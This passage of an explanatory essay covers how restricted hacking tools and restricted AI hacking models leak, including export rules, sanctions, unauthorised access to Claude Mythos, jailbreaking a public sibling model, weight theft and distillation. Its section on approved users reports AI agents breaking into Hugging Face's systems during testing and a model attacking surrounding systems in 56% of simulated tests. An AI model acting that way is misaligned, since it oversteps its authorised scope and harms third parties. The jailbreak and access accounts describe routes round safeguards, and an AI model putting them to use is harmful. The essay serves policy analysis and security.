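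P7 lets a thief take more from each infected phone. The thief can then afford to spend more on traffic to reach each victim, so the kit may remain profitable after vulnerable phones have become too rare for the older payload to make money. P7 did not make any more phones vulnerable, and Schwarzenbach notes that installing Apple's updates protects against it.

### Planned exploits and working exploits

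Criminals' code can make a kit look more capable than it is. In the MoldyRoost operation's code, Roshan and Stein found the newer kits, SilkPath and GhostWave, as branches in the script that picks a kit for each phone. A branch is only an instruction to load certain files, and some of those files were missing.

The GhostWave branch reuses DarkSword's loader, but the server selects which exploit to send, and the missing iOS 26.3 file is the fallback. According to Whale Alert's *Malicious ad campaign targets crypto wallet seed phrases on iPhones* (2026), the investigation found no proof that the newer iOS 26 branches worked.

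The exploits may have existed even though the files are missing. The operators may have kept their most valuable code on another server, which would fit with a script that lets the server choose. They may also have written the branches in advance, hoping to buy exploits later. An infected phone running one of the newer versions, or a copy of an exploit that researchers could test, would be much stronger evidence that the exploits existed.

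| Name | What researchers found | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| SilkPath | A branch for phones too new for Coruna, without the file it loads | None from the exposed code |
| GhostWave | A branch for phones with the DarkSword fixes, without its iOS 26.3 file | None for iOS 26 |
| DarkSword-PROV2 | A toolkit advertised for iOS 13 onward | Code analysis found possible attacks on two ranges of versions |
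| P7 | A payload on a bank employee's iPhone | An actual infection, after DarkSword had taken over the phone |

DarkSword-PROV2 falls between the extremes. EconoTimes' *Code Analysis Finds DarkSword-PROV2 Paths in Two iOS Ranges* (2026) reports that the toolkit had exploitable routes only for iOS 18.6 to 18.7.2 and iOS 26.0 to 26.1. That is far fewer versions than advertised, but the second range matters because the original DarkSword did not attack iOS 26. Reading the code can show that an attack should be possible, but not how reliably it works on real phones.

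Both ranges end just before iOS 18.7.3 and 26.2, the updates in which Apple fixed two of DarkSword's flaws. PROV2 therefore probably still relies on at least one of those flaws. Its developers may have made it work on iOS 26 largely by adapting the leaked code to a newer system with the same flaws. But Apple had already fixed two other DarkSword flaws in iOS 18.7.2 and 26.1, so on those versions PROV2 would need a substitute for them or get less control of the phone.

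## Laws, sanctions and secrecy rules meant to stop the spread

Software updates protect people from exploits that have already leaked. Governments also have rules meant to work before a leak, by reducing the number of flaws their agencies keep secret or by limiting who can buy and sell hacking tools. Most sales rules cover companies that trade openly, so they do little about thieves and insiders, who are already breaking the law.

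### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), whose current rules the White House published in November 2017, to decide which secret software flaws to disclose. Each disclosure reduces what an agency can lose in a later leak, because an exploit is worth much less to a thief once the software maker has fixed the flaw.

Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the procedure in the original 2010 charter. An agency that finds a zero-day recommends disclosing it or keeping it. Other agencies, including the CIA, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security, have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work, and if the agencies can't agree, they vote. Once a year, they reconsider each flaw they have kept. If the government learns that criminals or foreign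 adversaries are exploiting a flaw, the agencies have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

For several years, agencies mostly didn't follow the process. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, using an internal version of the policy. The NSA must have begun using EternalBlue in that period or earlier, since it had the exploit for more than five years before the leak. It isn't public whether the other agencies ever discussed the flaw it exploits.

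The process also exempts from review any flaw that an agency bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a similar understanding. The agency only has to report that it has the flaw. According to Zero Day, a seller needs a non-disclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers flaws that outsiders already know about and may be selling, which are among the least likely to stay secret. In RAND's data, exploits bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

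There is little public evidence of how well the process works. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that agencies disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws they had reviewed in earlier years. The office could not report how many of the 39 the software makers then fixed, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

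The page also omits how many flaws the agencies kept. Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. The published figures are consistent with the agencies having kept about three of the new flaws in 2023 (a 90% disclosure rate) or 29 (a 50% rate).

The law, as published by GovInfo, requires a classified annual report to Congress's intelligence committees on how many flaws were submitted and how many were disclosed. Only this reporting duty is set in law, so a president can change the rest of the process. Jason Healey, a former government cybersecurity strategist, told Zero Day he could imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default.

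### The dispute over secret flaws

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Senator Ron Wyden are among those who think secret flaws put the public at too much risk. Their best evidence is WannaCry, which locked hospital computers using an exploit the NSA had kept for years. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, adds that agencies can't reliably judge the danger in advance. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to do so, because other companies build its code into medical devices and banking machines without its knowledge.

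Richard Ledgett, the former NSA deputy director, and Rob Joyce, who published the 2017 rules as White House cybersecurity coordinator, argued that intelligence agencies need some secret flaws. An operation attributed to American and Israeli intelligence, for example, used several to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme (Washington Times, 2017). The best evidence that such flaws usually stay secret is RAND's study, which found that only about 5.7% are rediscovered each year.

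RAND's rate leaves out thefts such as the one that led to WannaCry. The expected harm to the public from keeping a flaw secret is the chance that it gets out by any route, multiplied by the harm if it does. Even a low chance matters when the harm could resemble WannaCry's.

The harm varies widely, though. An exploit that works only if the victim opens a link on one model of phone could not have spread as EternalBlue did. The argument for disclosure is therefore strongest for flaws in widely used software that a worm could exploit. An agency that keeps such a flaw secret should at least be ready to warn the software's maker as soon as it suspects a theft. For narrower flaws, whether to disclose depends on how much intelligence they yield, which outsiders can't assess.

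Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that a coming flood of flaws found with AI requires changes to the process. In *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, Ofonagoro (2026) reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's view that governments may have fewer flaws left to exploit if technology companies use AI to find and fix them continuously. Both effects could occur, with a flood of discoveries first and a shortage later. In either case, a secret flaw is more likely to be found or fixed soon, so an agency gains less time by keeping it. But a shortage would also make the remaining flaws more valuable, and agencies might become less willing to disclose them.

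The US government has meanwhile created another channel for handling flaws. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with other agencies, including the NSA, and with AI companies that volunteer. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle, though important questions were still open, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The clearinghouse could speed up fixes, but it could also alert the NSA to flaws that others have found, so it needs a clear rule on whether the agency may exploit them before a fix is out.

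### Export licences under the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls among 42 countries on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added hacking tools to the list. The controls cover systems that create, deliver or operate "intrusion software", along with the technology for developing it, so a vendor needs its government's permission to sell these abroad. Security researchers objected that the wording could also restrict sending ordinary warnings about software flaws across borders, and in 2017 the members exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

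A licence requirement covers the first legal sale. It lets a government refuse a customer, but each member applies the rules through its own law and decides for itself whom to refuse. Greece acknowledged in 2022 that it had licensed Intellexa to sell its Predator spyware to Madagascar. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, but only after a hacker had leaked files that made the company's customers public.

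Membership in the arrangement doesn't guarantee restraint either. Russia is a member, yet Operation Zero trades openly from St Petersburg. Israel, where NSO Group is based, is not a member and runs its own licensing system. Licensing rules also could not have stopped Peter Williams, who secretly sent Trenchant's code abroad. Export controls may have kept some tools from some buyers, but refused sales rarely become public, so there is no good count of them.

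### American limits on spyware firms

The United States has also acted against particular vendors. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO Group on a trade blacklist, which makes it hard for American companies to sell technology to the firm. In 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed serious security risks or that foreign governments were likely to misuse. In 2024 the Treasury sanctioned people and companies linked to Intellexa. Bloomberg Government's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2025) calls these the first US sanctions over the alleged misuse of spyware.

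These measures make it harder for a vendor to get supplies, customers and banking services, but they don't protect its code from theft. They also haven't put Intellexa out of business. Google found in December 2025 that the company was still using zero-days. Google also attributed more of the zero-days exploited in 2025 to surveillance vendors than to state espionage groups. The industry has survived the sanctions, though it might have grown faster without them.

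On 30 December 2025 the US Treasury removed three people from the sanctions list: Merom Harpaz, whom it had described as a top Intellexa executive; Andrea Gambazzi, whose company allegedly held the distribution rights to Predator; and Sara Hamou, a specialist in setting up offshore companies. According to StratNews Global, a US official told reporters that all three had "demonstrated measures to separate themselves" from Intellexa. The Record reported that it was unclear whether they still held their old roles.

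Lifting the sanctions makes sense if they really had left, because people have more reason to quit a sanctioned company when quitting gets the sanctions on them lifted. But the Treasury did not publish the evidence. In a February letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), senators complained that the Treasury had given the responsible committee no briefing or justification, and asked for one by the end of the month.

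NSO was still on the blacklist in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). But the government also wants private companies to do more hacking on its behalf. A presidential memorandum of 12 August directed officials to create a programme for this. Chertoff (2026) says in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that the programme raises novel questions for participants. If participating companies build or receive exploits, more employees will have the kind of access that Williams abused.

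### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring governments, companies and researchers together to discuss the market for commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 it produced a code of practice for how governments regulate, buy and use these tools. The French foreign ministry counted 21 governments in support at first, and the UK government (2025) reports that others, such as Belgium, joined later.

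The Pall Mall code of practice could affect the spread of hacking tools mainly through purchasing. Surveillance vendors sell to governments, so a vendor with poor security or abusive clients would have a financial reason to change if enough governments refused to buy from it. But *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025) describes the code as voluntary and non-binding, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty.

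The process has also drawn criticism that participants such as NCC Group and Thales don't sell the intrusion services that cause concern, The Record reported. Britain and France have since opened a private consultation on good practice for the industry. This may bring in more of the market, but vendors that profit from careless customers have little reason to take part. No published evidence shows that the code has stopped a sale or prevented a leak.

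### WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO Group

Meta's WhatsApp sued NSO Group for using its service to attack about 1,400 users in 2019. On 17 October 2025, Phyllis Hamilton, a federal judge in California, permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. She also cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. The final judgment was $4,447,190, Mealey's reported in *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025).

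That is about $3,200 for each person targeted. The whole judgment is well below the €8 million that Intellexa asked of a single government. Damages on this scale are unlikely to deter a vendor, so the injunction matters more. NSO told the court that the injunction could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. NSO had reason to exaggerate because it was asking the judge to suspend the order, but WhatsApp's users are clearly valuable targets. The judge refused to suspend the injunction while NSO appealed. The case was before a federal appeals court in May 2026, when the Committee to Protect Journalists joined ten other organisations in supporting the injunction (CPJ, 2026).

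The ban has been hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt of court, saying NSO had sent people malicious links in violation of the order. WhatsApp's evidence was a statement by Andrew Blaich, a Meta security engineer, who had found 23 new accounts with technical signs that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp would not explain those signs in detail, because NSO could then learn to avoid them.

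On 16 October Judge Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. According to *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026), she wrote that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting the detail it gave, and that it had not provided clear and convincing evidence. WhatsApp failed to prove that NSO had violated the injunction, but the ruling does not establish that NSO obeyed it.

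Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, warned that requiring such disclosures would give spyware companies complete impunity. Apple had already dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for fear of exposing security information. Hamilton's position is understandable, since a company accused of contempt must be able to answer the evidence. Courts can keep evidence from the public, as the court did with Trenchant's losses, but NSO's lawyers would normally need to see it. Such an injunction works best against violations that a platform can prove without revealing how it detects them.

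### How often restricted tools leak

To judge whether any of these controls reduces leaks, one would need to know what share of the tools held by governments and their suppliers leaked with and without it. The number of tools held is secret, and the count of leaked tools is incomplete.

Suppose ten tools are known to have leaked. If only 50 tools existed, one in five leaked, and an agency that commissions 20 more under the same conditions should expect about four of them to leak. If 5,000 existed, one in 500 leaked, and probably none of the agency's 20 will leak. The news reports about the ten leaks would be the same in both cases.

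Unseen leaks add to the uncertainty. If N tools existed, K are known to have leaked, and a fraction d of leaks becomes known, the share that leaked is K / (N × d). The table uses the same ten known leaks.

| Share of leaks that become known | Leak rate with 50 tools | Leak rate with 5,000 tools |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 0.2% |
| Half | 40% | 0.4% |
| One in ten | Impossible, since 100 tools would have leaked | 2% |

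Nobody has a good estimate of N or d. The VEP figures count the flaws that agencies disclosed in one year, not those they kept. The CIA and Trenchant learned of their losses only because outsiders published or offered the stolen material, so other thefts may have gone undetected.

Even K depends on what counts as one leak. Coruna could count as one leaked tool or 23 leaked exploits. The Shadow Brokers' files held many tools that may all have come from a single theft. Tools stolen together do not leak independently, so an average rate per tool would understate how much an agency can lose at once.

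Counting organisations avoids part of this problem. Anyone listing the main American hacking agencies before 2016 would have included the NSA and the CIA, so choosing them doesn't depend on knowing that they leaked. Both lost large stores of tools within a few years. Two agencies are far too few to calculate a rate from, but their losses are a good reason not to assume that money and secrecy rules will keep an archive safe.

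The known cases prove that restricted tools leak through theft and insider sales, and strongly suggest that attackers also copy them after seeing them used. These leaks have caused serious harm, from cancelled hospital appointments to stolen cryptocurrency. But the cases can't show whether a typical tool's chance of leaking is 20% or 0.2%. The congressional intelligence committees are closer to an answer because they receive the numbers of flaws reviewed and disclosed. If the agencies also reported how many tools they knew they had lost, and published the totals after several years, outsiders could at least calculate a minimum rate.

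## How restricted AI models leak

An AI model that can find flaws and write exploits can produce new hacking tools. A leaked exploit loses value as people install the fix, but someone with such a model can use it to look for another flaw. Several developers therefore use *restricted access*, offering their strongest hacking models only to approved users. They normally keep the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, on servers that they or a cloud company control, and users send requests over the network. This is more like the service that a surveillance vendor such as Intellexa sells than the code that Peter Williams took from Trenchant, because the developer can cut a user off.

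An outsider can still get into the running model, steal the weights, or train another model on its answers.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the kernel of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to full control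 of the machine.

Using Mythos took little expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had complete, working exploits by morning, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon, and it wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible first. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). That total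 overstates the programme's benefit so far, because finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker fixes it and people install the fix.

The choice of partners also gave Anthropic a lot of influence over who could defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to the strongest models as a new competitive advantage in the security industry. Even CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, lacked access to Mythos in April, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026).

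### How access works now

OpenAI gave a wider group of users access from the start. In April it opened GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer limits on security work, to users who passed its highest level of verification (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026)). In August it reorganised its scheme, Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen security requests to OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security research, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

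The tiers differ greatly in what the models will do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test using requests for advanced work such as building exploit chains. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model in Daybreak Blue completed 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Removing the outer filters changed little for these requests because the model itself still refused.

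GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is even more capable. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. During testing, it escaped a browser's sandbox using flaws it had discovered. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company would sell Astra to the public but at first allow only a small group of testers to use it for advanced security work.

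Anthropic has moved in the same direction. On 6 October it replaced its single level of verified access with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). It moved Glasswing's members into the top tier. All three tiers include Mythos models, but the safeguards differ by tier.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
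| Red Team Access | Writing exploits and testing systems with the owner's permission | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government | Up to 25 |

An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The upper tiers require background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic can enforce some rules directly. For instance, if an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. For other requirements, such as background checks, the organisation must attest that it complies, so Anthropic depends partly on its customers' honesty.

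A list of approved users also can't stop a model from attacking someone on its own. In 2026, during a test of exploit writing, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a simulation to see whether its models would attack the surrounding systems when the assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That result is encouraging for Astra, but limiting outside access would not have prevented the original incident, which happened during OpenAI's own testing.

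### The April access incident

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg reported that people outside the programme had been using Mythos since the first day. *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relied on documents and one unnamed person, who supplied screenshots and demonstrated the model live. The demonstration makes the access hard to doubt, but how the group used the model is less certain because that account came mainly from the same person.

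The users belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where members look for information about unreleased AI models. One of the users worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Bloomberg's account, as retold in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group used this person's access and guessed where the model was hosted, with help from details that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup.

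Other reports differ on how the group guessed the model's online location. The Next Web attributes the guess to the group's familiarity with how Anthropic names these locations, and doesn't mention Mercor. Both explanations could be right if the Mercor files revealed the naming pattern. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used the contractor's credentials, which would make this mainly a case of someone sharing a login. VKTR adds that the group tried several approaches before one worked.

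Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the activity had reached beyond that environment or affected its own systems. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Anthropic is not known to have published its findings, so Bloomberg's account of how the group got in remains unconfirmed.

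Bloomberg's source said that the group used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity. The Decoder describes the tasks as harmless. This is plausible for enthusiasts who wanted to try an unreleased model, and nobody has reported an attack by the group. But the source feared reprisals and had reason to describe the use as innocent. A record of the group's requests would show how it used the model, but Anthropic has not released one. The Verge, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026), said the group had reportedly accessed other unreleased Anthropic models.

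David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose each approved person has a one in 1,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, whether deliberately or by losing a password. If 25 people have access, the chance of at least one such leak in a year is about 2.5%. With 2,000 people it is

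1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%.

The true risk per person is unknown, and people at the same company share some of it. Still, Anthropic's limit of 25 users applies to each organisation, so 80 organisations at that limit would again have 2,000 users in total.

Lindner also concluded that China must already have accessed Mythos if a Discord group could, but no public evidence shows that any state did. The incident shows only that Anthropic's controls had a gap that a state could have used. Daring Fireball argued that either Anthropic's security was a colossal failure or Mythos was less dangerous than the company said. It seems more likely to me that the model was dangerous and its first known intruders happened to have no interest in hacking.

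### Defeating a public model's safeguards

An outsider may no longer need a login to a restricted model to use some of its abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its work in dangerous areas. Anyone who finds a reliable *jailbreak*, a way of making requests that gets past those safeguards, could therefore get some of the restricted abilities from Fable 5.2.

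This possibility led the US government to intervene in June 2026, days after Anthropic released the first Fable model. Amazon told the government that its researchers might have found a way around the safeguards, according to a news report reproduced by Rep. Liccardo's office. Anthropic said this appeared to have triggered the government's restrictions on Fable and Mythos, but disputed that the finding was serious. Mythos 5 became unavailable, and Anthropic later restored it to some US organisations with the government's approval.

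In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made five independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 36% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other filters and watches for suspicious accounts, so this is not an estimate of how often attackers succeed. But it shows why a developer needs to notice repeated attempts as well as refuse most of them.

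### Loss of the weights

Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other computers, where the developer cannot see or block requests. The thief can also train the model further to remove its refusals.

The best-known leak of model weights involved LLaMA, a family of language models that nobody considered a hacking tool. In February 2023 Meta began sending the weights to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall those that people had already saved. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about 130 gigabytes, less than a third of the size of the Hacking Team archive.

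The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when a model resembling one of its own appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In both cases the developer had given the files to outsiders, so nobody had to break into its servers. Developers of restricted hacking models avoid this risk by keeping the files themselves and selling access over the network, though a thief can still try to steal them.

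*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, identifies 38 kinds of attack that a thief might use to get a model's weights, including stealing passwords, exploiting zero-days, bribing staff and entering buildings. It also defines five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker.

| Security level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough scale of the attack |
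|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

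Nevo and colleagues concluded that no developer could yet reach the fifth level, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Even those agencies might struggle, since the NSA and the CIA both lost large archives of hacking tools.

The RAND team recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people reach them and tightly controlling the connections through which the model answers requests. A large model's size also makes it slower to steal. A trillion weights at two bytes each would take up about two terabytes. A thief could copy that in under five hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but would need more than 18 days at a hundredth of that speed. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Such a limit gives the developer time to notice a theft, but it would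 not stop someone who walked out with a storage drive, as Williams did.

Developers publish little detail about their current security. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for Astra and encrypted its *checkpoints*, the copies of a model saved during training. Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key, but the computers that run the model have to decrypt the weights, so an intruder on those computers may still reach them. Outsiders also can't tell from a list of measures which of RAND's five classes of attacker the company could withstand.

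As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading model's weights from its developer's own servers. That is mildly reassuring, since many people would like to have them. But a state that stole weights, like one that stole hacking tools, would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on the answers of a stronger model, called the teacher. Like Buckeye's probable copying of an NSA exploit, it works from outputs alone. A student may learn from thousands or millions of examples.

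Companies often use the technique on their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about using it on a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts might have looked like those of ordinary customers.

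On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported that month. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, Reuters reported in November. Distillation is a standard technique, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

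The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders can't easily check either view, because they would need to know what the companies trained their models on and how those models would have performed without distillation.

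Published experiments show that a student model can learn a lot from its teacher in some areas and little in others. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. In a small blind comparison, people preferred the student's answers about as often as the teacher's. But *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that such comparisons were misleading. The students in that study copied the teacher's confident style but gained little or nothing on tasks that the training examples did not cover well.

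Later results were stronger when the examples included detailed reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported training a medium-sized model on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own reasoning model, R1. The medium-sized model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model by trial and error, without R1's examples, it solved 47%. DeepSeek owned R1 and could use all its written reasoning, which American developers often hide from customers.

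None of these experiments measured hacking ability. A distiller should benefit from being able to use a program to check exploits and discard the ones that fail, but also needs a model that will answer hacking requests. At the rates in OpenAI's test, collecting 10,000 completed answers to advanced hacking requests would take about 670,000 requests to the public GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about 10,500 to GPT-5.6-Cyber. Restricting access therefore makes hacking ability harder to distil, provided that approved users don't pass their access on. It does much less to protect general programming skill, which also helps with finding flaws and which a distiller can freely copy from the public models.

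### What the outsider keeps

| Route | What the outsider holds | What the developer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Use of the full model, within whatever safeguards apply | Close the account or shut the model down |
| Stolen weights | A permanent copy of the full model | Almost nothing, once the copy has left |
| Distillation | A separate model, usually weaker than the original | Block further requests, but not the use of the finished student |

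A hosted model's clearest advantage over a leaked exploit is that its developer can end unauthorised access. Nobody could have switched off EternalBlue for everyone at once. The interruption of Mythos 5 in June showed that a developer can do this to an AI model, though it also cut off the defenders who were using it.

An intruder who spent two weeks using a model to find zero-days would still have them after the developer closed the account. The developer could limit the damage by reading the intruder's past requests and warning the makers of the affected software. Anthropic now keeps Mythos requests for 30 days by default, partly for such monitoring, although some approved customers are exempt.

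Someone who stole the weights could continue the same search indefinitely, without leaving a record. The thief would need expensive chips to run a very large model, which would exclude most individuals but not a government or a well-funded company. The copy would not improve when the developer released a better model, so its value would depend partly on how soon others could legitimately obtain something as good.

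Distillation captures less of a model's ability than the other kinds of leak, but a distilled model can spread the furthest. Its maker may release the weights for anyone to download, as several Chinese developers do with their models. People could then use whatever hacking ability it learned without an account with the original developer, and that developer's safeguards would not apply.

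## How long a restriction on an AI model can last

A restriction on a hacking model can end in four ways. Outsiders may get access that the developer fails to cut off, a thief may take the weights, another company may copy the ability by distillation, or a rival may develop the same ability and offer it more widely. The restriction lasts until the earliest of these events:

T = min(T_access, T_theft, T_copy, T_rival)

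Each T on the right is the time until that event happens. Better security can delay leaked access, theft and copying, but it has no effect on when a rival catches up. As an invented example, suppose that leaked access, theft and copying each have an independent 10% chance of happening in a year, and that a rival catches up after eight months. The chance that at least one of the three happens before then is 1 − 0.9^(3 × 8/12), or 19%. Halving all three risks lowers it to about 10%, but the restriction still can't last longer than eight months.

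A restriction can also end for some people long before it ends for others. A state that steals the weights has the whole model, while ordinary criminals may have to wait for a public model that is as good. A rival developer's model helps them only if the developer lets the public use it for hacking or if its safeguards are easy to defeat. Once several developers have models with the same hacking ability, the strength of the restriction depends on the least careful developer.

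### More holders, more leaks

Suppose 50 organisations have access to a model, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak within a year is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

With 200 holders, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after its June expansion, the chance is about 98%.

The 2% figure is invented, because nobody knows the real rate, just as nobody knows what share of government hacking tools leak. The leaks are probably not independent either, since many of these organisations use the same cloud companies, login software and contractors. Shared weaknesses lower the chance of at least one leak but raise the chance that several organisations will leak at once. The count of holders is also too low. The outsiders who got into Mythos Preview in April 2026 reportedly did so through an Anthropic contractor, which is not on the list of approved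 partners.

Leaked access ends the restriction only if the developer doesn't cut off that access. If the developer quickly catches nine out of ten leaks, each holder's risk of an uncaught leak falls from 2% to 0.2%.

| Approved holders | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Chance of at least one uncaught leak |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 33% |
| 1,000 | Almost certain | 86% |

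Good monitoring can therefore keep a list of 50 holders fairly safe, but not a list that grows without limit. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced hacking abilities. If 200,000 holders each had a one in 100,000 chance of an uncaught leak per year, the chance of at least one such leak within a year would be 86%. At that scale a developer can no longer keep the model away from untrustworthy people, so it has to rely mainly on what the model refuses to do.

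### How quickly other models caught up

| Date in 2026 | Time since 7 April | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations |
| 9 June | 63 days | Anthropic puts Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards |
| September | About five months | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rates "Critical" for hacking |
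| 1 December | 238 days | Britain's AI Security Institute reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest test network |

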